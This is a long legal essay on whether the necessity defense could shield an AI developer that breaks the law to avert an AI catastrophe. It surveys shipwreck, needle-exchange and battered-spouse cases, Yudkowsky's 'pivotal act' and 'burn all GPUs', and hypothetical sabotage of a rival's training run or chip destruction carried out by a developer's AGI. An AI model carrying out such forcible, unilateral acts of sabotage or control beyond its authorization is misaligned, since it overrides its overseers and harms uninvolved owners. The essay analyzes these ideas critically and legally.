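# The necessity defense and private lawbreaking to prevent an AI catastrophe

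## The legal idea of necessity and the acts in question

A defendant who raises the necessity defense to a criminal charge admits breaking the law but argues that obeying it would have led to a greater harm. American lawyers also call this defense the choice of evils. A common example is breaking into a cabin to survive a snowstorm. In *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, the philosopher Joel Feinberg (1977) imagined a backpacker trapped by a sudden blizzard in high mountain country. She smashes the window of a cabin that is locked and boarded up for the winter, and stays for three days, eating the owner's food and burning the owner's furniture to keep warm. Normally she would have no defense to a charge of breaking in, but in this case obeying the law would have meant freezing to death.

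The encyclopedia article *Justification: Necessity* gives the examples of a driver who runs a stop light to get a passenger to a hospital and a firefighter who destroys private property to clear a firebreak. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §703-302* describes someone driving at night without proper lights to fetch help for a fire. The offense is small in most of these cases, and the danger is physical and obvious in all of them. According to *§ 22.01 Basic Nature of the Defense*, a section of a criminal law treatise, the defense rarely succeeds, and when it does, some natural force has usually left a person to choose between a fairly minor offense and substantial harm.

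The cabin owner may also want the hiker to pay for the window. That is a matter for tort law, under which people sue over harm that others have done to them, and the owner can collect even if the hiker is not prosecuted. Feinberg thought the hiker plainly owes the money, for the same reason that a borrower owes a debt. He argued that if the emergency had cancelled the owner's right, there would be nothing to compensate, so the right survives and the hiker infringes it without acting wrongly. Under a similar rule in tort law, called private necessity, a person may use or damage another's property to protect herself or a few others but must pay for the damage. Public necessity covers damage done to avert a disaster to the whole community, traditionally with no duty to pay. A developer (a company that builds the most capable AI systems) that claimed to be saving everyone would presumably plead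 public necessity.

### Justified or excused

Criminal lawyers sort defenses into justifications and excuses. A justified act was permissible in the circumstances, while an excused act was wrong but the actor should not be blamed for it. Feinberg's hiker has a justification, but the Supreme Court of Canada treated someone in nearly the same position as having only an excuse.

The defendants in the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Perka, Nelson, Hines and Johnson* (1984) were smuggling marijuana by ship from Colombia to Alaska. The ship had mechanical trouble in bad weather, headed for the Canadian coast and ran aground. The captain feared it would capsize and had the cargo unloaded. Prosecutors charged the crew with importing the drug into Canada. The crew pleaded necessity and a jury acquitted them, but the Supreme Court agreed with the lower court that a new trial was needed, partly because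 the trial judge had not addressed whether the crew had a reasonable legal alternative. Justice Dickson, writing for the majority, illustrated the defense with a lost alpinist who breaks into a cabin to avoid freezing to death. Dickson wrote that normal human instinct compels the alpinist, so "the act was wrong but it is excused because it was realistically unavoidable."

Dickson refused to call such an act justified for two reasons. He thought that weighing one social policy against another was the legislature's work, and he did not want courts to second-guess it. He also thought that no legal system could let people break a law whenever they personally judged that it conflicted with some higher value.

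The law professor Donald Galloway, in *Necessity as a Justification*, answered with a second alpinist. This one is in no danger himself and breaks into the cabin to get help for somebody else. On the court's theory he has a defense only if instinct compelled him, and if it did, he deserves no praise for the rescue. Galloway found that backwards: people acquit the rescuer because they value what he chose to do. I̶t̶ 

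matters for AI which of them is right, because a developer acting against a catastrophe would look much more like the second climber. It would act deliberately, probably after several meetings, and on behalf of other people. An excuse built on compulsion fits such an actor badly.

American law more readily treats necessity as a justification. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute drafted as a model for state statutes, does so. In *Commonwealth v. Capitolo*, a Pennsylvania opinion that a higher court later reversed, Judge Spaeth quoted the drafters' comment that necessity "affords a general justification for conduct that otherwise would constitute an offense." But the same comments reflect some of Dickson's worry, stating that the balancing of evils cannot rest on "the private judgment of the actor."

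Whether an act is labeled justified or excused has practical effects beyond the defendant's own trial. The encyclopedia article *Justification: Theory* explains that the law allows force in self-defense against an excused attacker, such as an insane one, but not against a justified one. If the hiker's break-in is justified, an owner who arrives during the storm is not allowed to throw her out. The treatise section *§ 17.05 Justification versus Excuse* says that someone who assists a justified act commits no crime, because the act is lawful. If a company sabotaged a competitor, these rules could give one firm's assessment of a danger large consequences for other people. A finding of justification would protect every engineer who knowingly helped and would take away the competitor's right to resist by force.

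### Duress, self-defense and defense of others

In *United States v. Bailey* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished necessity from the related defense of duress. Traditionally, duress covered threats from other people and necessity covered physical forces. If A destroys a dike because B threatens to kill him otherwise, A pleads duress. If A destroys it to keep a flood away from more valuable property, A pleads necessity. The Court added that modern cases have blurred the distinction.

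A rival's dangerous AI project fits neither case well. It differs from a flood because people create the danger, and from B's threat because the rival is not ordering anyone to commit a crime.

*Bailey* involved prisoners who escaped from custody and blamed threats and conditions in the jail. They lost because they did not offer adequate evidence of a genuine effort to surrender once the pressure eased. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that a prisoner who flees a burning jail may well have a defense, since he is "not to be hanged because he would not stay to be burnt." It also said that under any definition of duress or necessity, the defense fails if the defendant had a reasonable, legal alternative.

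Self-defense and defense of others rest on a different idea from necessity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self Defense* distinguishes two ways to justify harming someone. Necessity fits the first, the lesser-evil justification, in which the person harmed has a right against the harm but one may infringe it for a sufficiently important good. The standard case is a runaway trolley heading for five innocent people, which a bystander can turn onto a side track where it will kill one. Self-defense normally fits the second, which is based on the harmed person's liability to defensive harm. An attacker who poses an unjust threat has lost the right not to be harmed to stop it.

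Feinberg distinguishes self-defense from a lesser evil by asking who is owed compensation afterwards. Nobody thinks that a person who kills a murderous attacker must compensate the attacker's heirs. In a case Feinberg borrows from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, the attacker drives a tank with a child tied to the front, and the defender can survive only by blowing up the tank. The defender owes the driver nothing, but has a strong obligation to make things right somehow with the child's parents. So one act can be self-defense toward one person and a lesser evil toward another. Most drastic acts against an AI danger would be mixed in this way, because computer systems have many users and few of them threaten anyone.

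### The pivotal act

The question arises for AI because some people who expect a catastrophe have concluded that a single developer may have to prevent it by force. They call this a pivotal act. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, defines pivotal acts on a page now hosted by the discussion site LessWrong as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later." According to the page, by late 2021 researchers were using the term for good events that upset the gameboard, meaning that they settle a win or make one far more likely.

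Yudkowsky deliberately defines "pivotal act" narrowly so that people can't stretch it to cover any project with some faint relevance to safety. He compares the future to a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for bad. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10 to 90 percent is pivotal, while one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent is highly desirable but not pivotal. The post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* criticizes some people's use of the term for anything that delays advanced AI by a few years or decades.

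The definition does not require a crime. One of Yudkowsky's examples is an AI that makes running copies of fifty human researchers and speeds them up ten-thousandfold, so that they have time to work out how to make AI safe. The example that raises the legal question comes from his *AGI Ruin* (2022). AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human or greater abilities. Yudkowsky argues that the chips and the know-how are spreading, so that two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, even if the leader is careful and builds something harmless. He concludes that the leader has to use its own AGI, while few others have one, for a single act that stops everyone else from building a lethal one.

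"The example I usually give," he writes, "is 'burn all GPUs'", meaning the graphics chips on which developers train AI. He does not think anyone would actually want to do this with a powerful AGI, because it would be needlessly difficult to do safely. All the pivotal acts he knows of lie outside what people are willing to discuss in public, so he picked one that he can truthfully say he does not advocate. He calls it a mild overestimate of the power required, and admits that if it were not an overestimate, it would be the correct answer and he could not deny advocating it. He therefore disowns this particular act but still claims that something nearly as drastic has to happen, since he holds that "There are no pivotal weak acts."

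In the same essay, Yudkowsky says he would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal task with a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. Only someone who already believes that the alternative is almost certain death for everyone would see this as the lesser evil.

### Critch's objection

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Andrew Critch, another researcher who takes the danger of extinction seriously, objected to plans to shut down all other AGI projects "forcibly", meaning by methods that violate or threaten to violate private property or norms of public communication. He lists sabotage of computers and hardware, mass media campaigns, and threats. He wrote that he had met at least a dozen people who seriously favored such plans, but that the successful AI companies did not seem to share the view.

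Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue after the first safe AGI, somebody will probably build an unsafe one. But he denies that the first developer should therefore attack the other projects. He argues that well before a company has AGI, it will have surprising capabilities that it can show to influential outsiders, who can then help bring in regulation.

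Critch also thinks the intention does damage long before any act. A company that has it must hire people who will tolerate an adversarial stance toward the rest of the world, and they will come to distrust other institutions and eventually one another. Competitors who learn of the plan will fear for their property and even their physical safety, and will race harder and take more risks. If the company gets a powerful system, its staff will feel pressure to use it before someone stops them. He thinks humanity should develop the ability to destroy hardware in an emergency, but AGI companies should not be the ones to plan it.

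One commenter replied that people who favor unilateral acts are not committing a fallacy but are more pessimistic about convincing governments and global institutions, and that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." This seems to be the central disagreement, and it closely matches the rule in *Bailey*. If Critch is right that outsiders will listen, the developer has a reasonable, legal alternative and the defense fails. Even if the pessimists are right, the developer still has to prove it to a court, which is one of the institutions it doubted it could convince.

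In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch proposed that many states and companies could each carry out part of a large change, such as a worldwide network able to shut down machines that run rogue AI. A commenter, evidently Yudkowsky, asked what violence would await countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" "to be frank about these things being scary." That is a fair reply to a vague proposal, but it does not address Critch's point about who should act. This point matters a good deal in law, because a government can change the law, while a company would have to break it.

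### Four acts

Legislatures and courts wrote these doctrines for fires, storms and prison escapes. Applying them to an AI developer is an argument by extension, and its strength depends on how closely a given act resembles the old cases. Four hypothetical acts make the comparison definite:

1. A developer destroys its own model in defiance of a contract or a government order.
2. A developer enters another firm's servers without permission to stop its own escaped AI agent, a system that takes actions on computers by itself.
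3. A developer secretly sabotages a rival's training run, the long computation that produces a new model.
4. A developer disables advanced chips worldwide.

Only the worldwide attack on chips is a pivotal act in Yudkowsky's sense. The other three might avert one danger while leaving the rest of the field unchanged. The acts also differ in whom they hurt. A developer that destroys its own model breaks a promise or disobeys an official, but doesn't damage a stranger's property. The firm whose servers hold the escaped agent is like the cabin owner, except that the developer built the agent, whereas the hiker did not cause the blizzard. The rival with the training run is the closest of the four to an attacker, though it may be doing nothing illegal and may believe that its own model is the safe one. The attack on chips would mostly hurt owners who have threatened nobody.

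## How the criminal defense is worded and when a jury hears it

Judges set limits on the necessity defense long before legislatures wrote it down. In two of the best-known cases, one American and one English, shipwrecked sailors killed other people to stay alive. Both cases ended in convictions and short prison terms.

### Two shipwrecks

The American ship *William Brown* struck an iceberg in 1841, 250 miles from land, on its way from Liverpool to Philadelphia. The captain, the crew and about half of the passengers got into two boats, and the other thirty-one passengers went down with the ship. According to the Federal Judicial Center's case summary, *Associate Justice Henry Baldwin, United States v. Holmes (1842)*, the larger boat was leaking and overloaded, and when the weather worsened about a day after the wreck, the crew began throwing passengers overboard to lighten the load. They killed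 sixteen passengers and no crew members. A passing ship rescued the rest the next morning. Alexander Holmes was the only crewman the authorities could find in Philadelphia, so prosecutors charged him alone, with manslaughter.

In *United States v. Holmes*, heard in the U.S. Circuit Court, Holmes's lawyers argued that people facing certain death need not wait until the last moment to act. "They ask us to wait until the boat has sunk," one said of the prosecution. Justice Henry Baldwin told the jury that necessity could make a killing lawful, but he set strict limits on the defense. The peril had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no alternative." Sailors also had a duty to face danger before their passengers did, so a sailor who wasn't needed to work the boat could not save himself at a passenger's expense. If people could see that destruction was certain but still some way off, they had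 to consult one another and agree on a fair way to choose who would die.

The jury convicted Holmes and recommended mercy. He could have received three years in prison and a $1,000 fine, but Baldwin sentenced him to six months and a $20 fine.

Baldwin's rule about consultation applied to people sharing a lifeboat, and it extends only loosely to a company and the public. Still, Baldwin thought that people who had time to consult had a duty to do so, and a developer that foresees a catastrophe months ahead has far more time than Holmes had.

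In the English case, Captain Thomas Dudley, Edwin Stephens, a man named Brooks and seventeen-year-old Richard Parker were adrift in an open boat in 1884 after losing their yacht in a storm. According to the Oxford blog Practical Ethics (2009), Dudley proposed drawing lots to decide whom the others would eat, but Brooks objected. Dudley and Stephens killed Parker with a penknife that night. The three men lived on his body for four days until a ship rescued them.

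The jury at Dudley and Stephens's murder trial found the facts and left the legal question to a panel of senior judges. The jurors thought that the men would probably have died without eating the boy, and that he would probably have died first anyway. They also found that there was no greater necessity for killing him than for killing any of the men. In *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*, Lord Coleridge ruled for the Queen's Bench Division that this was murder. "Who is to be the judge of this sort of necessity?" he asked, objecting that the defense would leave the decision to the person who stood to gain from it. The court sentenced the defendants to death, but the Crown later commuted the sentence to six months in prison.

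Coleridge doubted that necessity excused even theft. He cited an older authority, Lord Hale, for the view that a starving man who steals food is guilty, and noted that Lord Bacon had disagreed. Bacon's view has since prevailed, and American judges now cite stealing food from a cabin to survive as a standard example of the defense. The law treats killing differently, but Coleridge's question about who is to judge necessity applies to any private actor, whether or not anyone dies.

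### The Model Penal Code

Most American states now have a statute on necessity, and many of these statutes follow the model that the American Law Institute adopted in 1962. Section 3.02 of the Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985) covers an act that a person believes he must do to prevent "a harm or evil" to himself or someone else. It does not require the danger to be imminent. The drafters left this requirement out deliberately, since their section on self-defense allows only force that is "immediately necessary" against an attack "on the present occasion." The belief also does not have to be reasonable, at least at this first step.

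Clause (a) also requires that the harm avoided be greater than the harm the broken law was meant to prevent. The judge or jury, not the actor, weighs these harms. Carolina Academic Press' *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022) explains that the Code does not specify whether the judge or the jury should do so.

Under section 3.02, a court accepts a developer's honest beliefs about the facts as its starting point but decides for itself which harm is worse. If a developer honestly but wrongly thinks that a rival's model is about to kill thousands of people, the court starts from that belief. But the court can reject the developer's sincere view that losing its lead to a rival is worse than burglary.

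Clause (b) removes the defense where the law already deals with the situation, and clause (c) removes it where the legislature plainly meant to exclude it. A second subsection limits the defense for people who were reckless or negligent in causing the danger or in judging what they had to do. Section 3.01 leaves civil claims untouched, so a developer that escaped conviction might still have to pay for the damage.

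States that follow the model differ on whether the harm must be imminent, which matters when the danger is distant. The *Pennsylvania Crimes Code* uses nearly the same wording as the model and doesn't mention imminence. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Choice of evils* also copies the model closely but requires the harm to be "imminent." A developer that acted a year before the expected catastrophe could at least argue that Pennsylvania's text covers what it did, but Hawaii's text would be against it.

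### California, New York and the federal courts

California has no statute on necessity. Its courts made the defense themselves, and in the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Hsiung* (2026), an animal-rights activist's appeal against trespass convictions, the judges restated the usual six elements from two older cases, *People v. Pepper* and *People v. Heath*. Trial judges have a standard text to read to the jury, the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025). Under this instruction the defendant must prove all of the following:

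1. There was an emergency, and the defendant acted to protect himself or someone else from a significant harm or evil.
2. He had no adequate lawful way of doing so.
3. What he did was no more dangerous than what he prevented.
4. He really believed that he had to do it.
5. A reasonable person in his position would have believed the same.
6. He had not substantially contributed to the emergency.

The fifth element makes California stricter than the Model Penal Code about mistaken beliefs. A developer in California would need a belief that ordinary jurors could find reasonable, and a sincere prediction of catastrophe might not qualify. The list from *Pepper* mentions an emergency only in the element about whether the defendant helped cause it, while the instruction also requires that he acted in an emergency. This difference has little practical effect because the California Court of Appeal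 reads the state's cases as uniformly requiring one.

New York's statute is stricter still. *Justification; generally* (New York State Senate, 2014) requires the act to be an emergency measure against an imminent injury that is about to occur "through no fault of the actor." The injury may be public or private, which would help a defendant who claims to have acted for everyone. But the need to avoid that injury must "clearly outweigh" the need to avoid the harm that the broken law exists to prevent, judged by "ordinary standards of intelligence and morality." The defense also cannot rest on the argument that the law is a bad one, so a developer could not justify defying a government order merely by arguing that the order was unwise.

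Federal courts use a four-part test, and in a recent case they applied it to a man in a situation close to that of Feinberg's stranded backpacker. Philip Powers got lost hiking in the Arizona desert in 2018 and set three fires in national forests to signal for help. One of them spread over 230 acres and cost the Forest Service $293,413.71 to put out. By the second day Powers was drinking his own urine. A doctor testified that he would probably have died within 24 hours without rescue, but a magistrate judge convicted him of seven misdemeanors.

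The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, affirmed in *United States v. Powers* (2025). Under its test, a defendant must show that he chose the lesser of two evils, acted to prevent imminent harm, reasonably expected his conduct to prevent it, and had no other legal alternatives. The court judges all four parts objectively. It also clarified that the action taken against the danger must itself be reasonable, and Powers failed that requirement for all three fires. He lit the first in dry brush a few feet from a fire pit, while he still had food, water and shelter. He left the second smoldering when he walked away.

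*Powers* shows that even a person who is truly in danger of dying can lose the necessity defense by averting the danger carelessly. Anyone who pleads necessity after a large, poorly controlled act could lose the defense for the same reason. Of the developer's four acts, disabling chips worldwide would be the hardest to defend on this point, because it would affect so many people outside the dispute.

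### England, Canada and Germany

English judges have developed two separate defenses. Duress of circumstances grew out of driving cases in the 1980s, such as that of a man who drove onto the pavement to escape a gang. It requires that the accused reasonably feared death or serious injury, and that a sober person of reasonable firmness might have reacted the same way. It is no defense to murder. Necessity in the stricter sense is rarer. The Court of Appeal relied on it in 2000, in *Re A*, to let surgeons separate conjoined twins in an operation certain to kill the weaker one. Lord Justice Brooke required that the act be needed to avoid an inevitable and irreparable evil, that the surgeons do no more than was reasonably necessary, and that the evil they inflicted not be disproportionate to the evil avoided. He did not require an emergency in the ordinary sense. But the hospital had gone to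 court before operating, which resolved Coleridge's question about who was to judge.

Canada's Supreme Court, which had treated necessity as an excuse in *Perka*, set out the test more fully in *R. v. Latimer* (2001). Robert Latimer had killed his severely disabled twelve-year-old daughter, who was in constant pain, and he pleaded necessity. The court required an imminent peril, no reasonable legal alternative, and proportion between the harm inflicted and the harm avoided. The peril must be about to happen and virtually certain, not just foreseeable or likely. The court agreed with the trial judge's decision to keep the defense from the jury and upheld Latimer's life sentence. Few forecasts about AI could meet that standard of certainty, and even people who think a catastrophe is likely disagree widely about when it would come.

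Germany's Criminal Code treats necessity as a justification in section 34 and as an excuse in section 35. Under section 34, a person may commit an otherwise criminal act to avert a present danger to life, property or another legal interest if nothing else will avert it, the interest protected substantially outweighs the one harmed, and the act is an appropriate means. German courts count a lasting danger as present if it could turn into harm at any time, which might help a developer more than the English word "imminent" does. Section 35 excuses a person who acts unlawfully to avert a danger to their own life, limb or freedom, or that of a relative or someone else close to them. A company acting for humanity at large would therefore have to rely on section 34.

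| Test | Must the danger be imminent? | Justification or excuse? | Does it bar an actor at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Penal Code, section 3.02 | No | Justification | Partly, for crimes of recklessness or negligence |
| California | Yes, an emergency | No clear label; a policy decision not to punish | Yes, if he substantially contributed |
| New York, section 35.05 | Yes | Justification | Yes |
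| Federal courts (Ninth Circuit) | Yes | Justification | Undecided |
| England, necessity | Not strictly | Usually seen as justification | Unsettled |
| England, duress of circumstances | Yes | Usually seen as excuse | Yes, if he knowingly ran the risk |
| Canada | Yes | Excuse | Partly, if the emergency was clearly foreseeable |
| Germany, section 34 | A present danger, which may be a lasting one | Justification | Not in the text, but fault can affect the weighing |
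| Germany, section 35 | The same | Excuse | Usually, if he caused the danger |

The labels are less consistent in practice than in the table. The Ninth Circuit classed necessity as a justification in *Powers*, but its model jury instruction is titled *5.8 Necessity (Legal Excuse)*.

### Whether the defense exists in federal law

An American developer that broke into another firm's servers or sabotaged its training run would probably face charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. States have computer-crime laws too, but a defendant in a federal prosecution cannot use California's or New York's necessity defense. The Act has no necessity clause and Congress has never passed a general one, so the developer would have to ask a federal judge to apply the defense without a statute.

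In *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether federal judges may recognize a necessity defense that no statute provides. The cooperative was a nonprofit that supplied marijuana to patients under a 1996 California law. The federal government won an injunction to stop it, but the cooperative openly disobeyed, arguing that its patients needed the drug. All eight justices who took part agreed that the cooperative should lose, because Congress had already decided in the drug statute that marijuana had no accepted medical use.

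Justice Thomas, writing for five justices, went further and called it "an open question" whether federal courts may ever recognize a necessity defense that a statute does not provide. His main reason was that Congress defines federal crimes by statute, whereas English judges developed both crimes and defenses through their own decisions. Judges who add an exception to a statute are arguably doing Congress's work. Thomas observed that the Court had never held necessity to be a valid defense to a federal crime. In *Bailey*, the case of the escaped prisoners, the defendants had lost for other reasons, and nobody had argued that the escape statute might allow no such defense.

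Justice Stevens, joined by Justices Souter and Ginsburg, called these remarks "pure dictum," meaning that they were unnecessary to the decision and do not bind later courts. The government had not asked for them. Stevens pointed out that in *Bailey* the Court had set out what evidence a prisoner must offer before a jury can consider duress or necessity. That is a fair reply, since it would be odd to set conditions for a defense that might not exist.

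Lower federal courts have mostly proceeded as if Stevens were right. The Ninth Circuit refined the elements of the defense in *Powers* in 2025 without suggesting that it might be unavailable, and revised its model instruction the same year. A developer tried in California could therefore plead necessity in federal court today. But the developer would have no Supreme Court holding to rely on, and prosecutors could use Thomas's opinion to argue that the hacking statute rules out the defense. The Supreme Court would be tempted to settle the question in a case with a powerful company as the defendant and global stakes.

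### From the offer of proof to the verdict

Before a defendant can tell the jury that he acted to prevent something worse, his lawyers must make an offer of proof, which is a summary for the judge of the evidence they would present. They can do this before or during the trial. In the federal courts of the western states, the offer must cover all four parts of the test before the defendant can present any evidence of necessity, under the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Martin Gutierrez-Barba*. A developer's offer would probably include internal safety tests, expert forecasts and records of its attempts to get help from the authorities.

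The judge then decides whether the evidence, if true, would be sufficient to support the defense. According to the commentary on the Ninth Circuit model instruction, the judge reads the evidence in the way most favorable to the defendant and asks whether it would establish every element. California judges ask whether a reasonable jury that accepted all of the evidence could find the act justified. New York's statute directs the judge to rule on whether the claimed facts, if proved, would amount to a defense. Canadian judges ask whether the plea has an "air of reality."

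Most necessity claims fail at this stage. A defendant who has strong evidence on three of the four federal elements but none on the fourth cannot take the defense to the jury, and the judge can exclude the evidence on all four. Jurors may then hear that the defendant broke in but not why. In *United States v. Brito*, the Ninth Circuit upheld a ruling that barred a defendant from presenting necessity at trial.

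Courts sometimes allow the defense. In *In re Eichorn*, a 1998 California case, a homeless man had broken a city ban on sleeping in parks. The appeals court held that he was entitled to a necessity instruction because lack of sleep is arguably a significant evil and he could not afford to sleep anywhere else. The harm he faced was modest but immediate, and his offense was minor.

This screening would matter a great deal to a developer, whose best hope might be a jury that had heard well-known scientists describe human extinction and felt some sympathy, as the Holmes jury did. A judge first asks narrower questions, such as what was about to happen that day and whom the company had called. If an element of the defense is missing, the size of the catastrophe does not make up for it.

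If the evidence is sufficient, the defense presents it at trial, and the judge reads the jury an instruction such as California's, which lists six elements. The jurors decide whether they believe the evidence and whether it satisfies each element. If the judge wrongly refuses to give the instruction, the defendant can appeal, and the higher court considers the legal question afresh.

Jurisdictions differ on who must prove or disprove the defense. In California and the Ninth Circuit, the defendant must prove each element by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that each is more likely true than not. Under the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, the defendant only has to produce some evidence, and the prosecution must then disprove the defense beyond a reasonable doubt. New York, England and Canada also put this burden on the prosecution.

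This difference in the burden of proof could decide a close case. Suppose the jurors accept everything else in a developer's defense but think there is only a 40 percent chance that it had no lawful alternative. In California the defense fails, because 40 percent is less than half. In New York the same jurors should acquit, because prosecutors have not disproved the defense beyond a reasonable doubt. Jurors are likely to be similarly unsure about what an untested AI system would have done.

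### Whether a company can plead necessity

Nearly all the defendants in these cases are individuals, but in *Oakland Cannabis* an organization and its executive director pleaded necessity. None of the justices objected that an organization cannot raise the defense. This is weak support for the view that organizations can raise it, because the case was a civil suit for an injunction and the organization lost on other grounds.

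The Model Penal Code is clearer. Its definition of "actor" includes corporations where relevant, so a company can in principle use section 3.02. It is harder to say whose belief counts as the company's. For most crimes the Code itself defines, a corporation is guilty only if its board or a senior manager ordered, carried out or recklessly tolerated the act, so the natural rule would be to look at what those people believed. If the board voted to sabotage a rival because it expected a catastrophe, its belief would presumably count as the company's. If the directors privately doubted the danger and wanted to slow a competitor down, an engineer's sincere fear should not give the company a defense, though it might give the engineer one.

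The individuals would also need the defense. Under the Code, people who commit a crime in a corporation's name are as liable as if they had acted for themselves, so a chief executive could not avoid liability by attributing the crime to the company.

Where necessity is only an excuse, a company has a weaker claim to it. Canada's version is based on human instinct under extreme pressure, and a corporation has no instincts. German criminal law does not convict companies, although regulators can fine them, so the managers would be the ones to plead necessity there.

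Justice Stevens raised a different difficulty in a footnote to *Oakland Cannabis*. He wrote that the cooperative had not been forced to choose between breaking the law and letting patients suffer, because it had chosen to become a distributor. He added that it could not rely on the choice the patients faced, which differed from its own. If later courts adopted this reasoning, a developer could not claim necessity merely by pointing to the danger to everyone else. It would have to show that it had itself been forced to choose between two evils, and prosecutors would answer that it had chosen freely to build advanced AI.

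## How near the danger must be

Alexander Holmes's lawyers complained that the prosecution wanted the crew to wait until the lifeboat had sunk. Courts and scholars still disagree about how long a person has to wait before acting. Some read imminence to mean that the harm itself must be about to happen, while others read it to mean that the last effective chance to prevent the harm must be about to pass, even if the harm would come later.

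The criminal law scholar Paul Robinson shows how the two readings differ with an example quoted at length in law professor Kimberly Ferzan's 2004 article *Defending Imminence*. A kidnapper tells his captive that he will kill him in a week. Every morning, when the kidnapper brings food, the captive could kill him and escape. On the first reading, the captive has to wait until the kidnapper is standing over him with a knife. Robinson thinks this is wrong, and that the test should be how soon the victim must respond, not how soon the blow will come. Israel's Supreme Court leaned toward this view when it accepted that a bomb set to explode in days or even weeks could be an imminent danger.

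It also matters which event has to be near. The philosopher Uwe Steinhoff argues in *Self-Defense and Imminence* (2015) that self-defense requires an imminent attack but not an imminent injury. In his example, a painless ray gun kills its victim ten years after the shot, and the victim can defend himself when the attacker is about to fire. People could similarly lose control of an AI system long before anyone died, and a developer might persuade a court that the loss of control is the event that has to be near. But Steinhoff is writing about people who show that they mean to attack, and an AI catastrophe might happen without anyone intending it.

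### Statutes with and without the word

The Model Penal Code comes close to the second reading. Its necessity section leaves out imminence, and its test for self-defense is whether force is "immediately necessary." Fritz Allhoff (2019), in *Self-Defense Without Imminence*, quotes the drafters' comment explaining why they avoided the older language of imminence. They wanted to let a person disable an assailant who was leaving to fetch reinforcements, even though the attack would come only when the others arrived.

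Most states did not adopt the Code's approach. Allhoff lists seven whose self-defense statutes do, and several times as many that require an imminent attack as well as necessary force. Some necessity statutes also require imminence. Missouri's and New York's cover only an emergency measure against an "imminent public or private injury." Canada has the same requirement.

Ferzan notes that courts in states that use the Model Penal Code's "immediately necessary" wording instead of "imminent" have typically required a closer danger than the wording suggests. In Nebraska, which follows the Code, a prisoner named Schroeder owed $3,000 in gambling debts to a cellmate known for sexual violence. The cellmate said he might collect some of it that night while Schroeder slept. Schroeder lay awake for some hours and then stabbed him. The Nebraska Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's refusal to let the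 jury consider self-defense, because it did not want to legalize "preventive assaults" based on threats alone. A dissenting judge thought the whole night counted as one occasion.

Alaska's self-defense section did not mention imminence, but an appeals court found the requirement in the code's definition of "force." The defendant, Ha, had shot a man in the back the morning after the man beat him and threatened to kill him. The court held that even a reasonable fear of being killed someday did not allow Ha to hunt the man down.

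These are self-defense cases, and courts could treat necessity differently. Still, a developer would be taking a risk if it relied on a necessity statute that leaves out the word "imminent", because judges have restored the requirement before.

### The needle exchange

Massachusetts courts require "a clear and imminent danger, not one which is debatable or speculative." In 1993 they applied this test to two men who had been trying to slow the spread of AIDS. Harry Leno, a recovered addict, had started a needle exchange in Lynn, where he and Robert Ingalls swapped 150 to 200 clean needles for used ones every Wednesday evening. State law prohibited distributing needles without a prescription, and police arrested the two men in June 1991.

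Their evidence was strong. An official from New Haven, Connecticut, testified that Yale researchers had estimated a 33 percent reduction in new infections among people who used the city's needle exchange. A Massachusetts health official put the fatality rate of AIDS at "essentially 100%." The trial judge still refused to instruct the jury on necessity, and the state's highest court agreed.

In *Commonwealth v. Leno* (1993), Justice Abrams assumed for the sake of argument that the harm the defendants were preventing outweighed the harm of breaking the law. That assumption did not help them, because Massachusetts courts decide whether a danger is imminent without comparing the harms. She treated AIDS as a long-term hazard and wrote that preventing possible future harm does not excuse "a current systematic violation of the law."

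Abrams called the danger debatable because people still disagreed about the best response to it. Chief Justice Liacos, who agreed with the result, described the expert evidence on needle exchanges as "overwhelming and uncontroverted," but Abrams pointed out that some states banned the sale of needles without a prescription and others did not. A developer could have the same problem even if every expert accepted its account of the danger, because the experts would probably still disagree about what to do.

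The defendants spoke of an eventual reduction in the epidemic, and the court addressed that argument. They did not base their case on the more immediate danger to an addict about to share a needle on a particular Wednesday, who might have been minutes from infection.

David Magadini, a homeless man who went indoors to escape the cold, had seven trespass convictions for being in private buildings in Great Barrington in 2014. Justice Hines (2016) recorded that five of the incidents were in February and March. The same court applied the same test as in Leno's case but held that Magadini could ask a jury to find his winter entries necessary, according to the Harvard summary *Homeless Persons May Raise Defense of Necessity to Criminal Trespass Charges* (2016). The danger was already present each time he went in from the cold, even though he broke the law repeatedly and could predict every autumn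 that he would need shelter. A developer would likewise have a stronger case with evidence about a particular AI system on a particular day than with evidence about the general direction of the field.

### The sleeping husband

Judy Norman's case is the best-known American decision on whether a person can act against a danger that seems certain but is not immediate. Her husband had beaten her for about twenty years, forced her into prostitution and often threatened to kill her. The day before she killed him, sheriff's deputies came to the house and told her they needed a warrant to arrest him. She said he would kill her if she filed a complaint. She took an overdose that evening and survived. The next day she told him she might have him committed for treatment, and he said he would cut her throat before anyone reached him. That night she shot him while he slept.

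The trial judge did not let the jury consider self-defense. The jury convicted Norman of voluntary manslaughter, and she was sentenced to six years in prison. Justice Mitchell (1989), writing for the state's Supreme Court in *State of North Carolina v. Judy Ann Laws Norman*, upheld the conviction. An expert had testified that Norman believed her death was inevitable. Mitchell answered that believing something is inevitable "at some indefinite point in the future" is not the same as believing it is imminent. He relied on a dictionary definition of imminent danger as danger that must be met instantly, with no time to call for help. In his view, Norman had "ample time and opportunity" to do something else.

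Justice Martin dissented. He thought judges should keep the requirement but apply it from the defendant's point of view, considering everything she knew. Norman had sought help from the deputies and the welfare office, and her husband had found her whenever she left. If she could not escape, the next attack could kill her, and it was never safe to wait for it.

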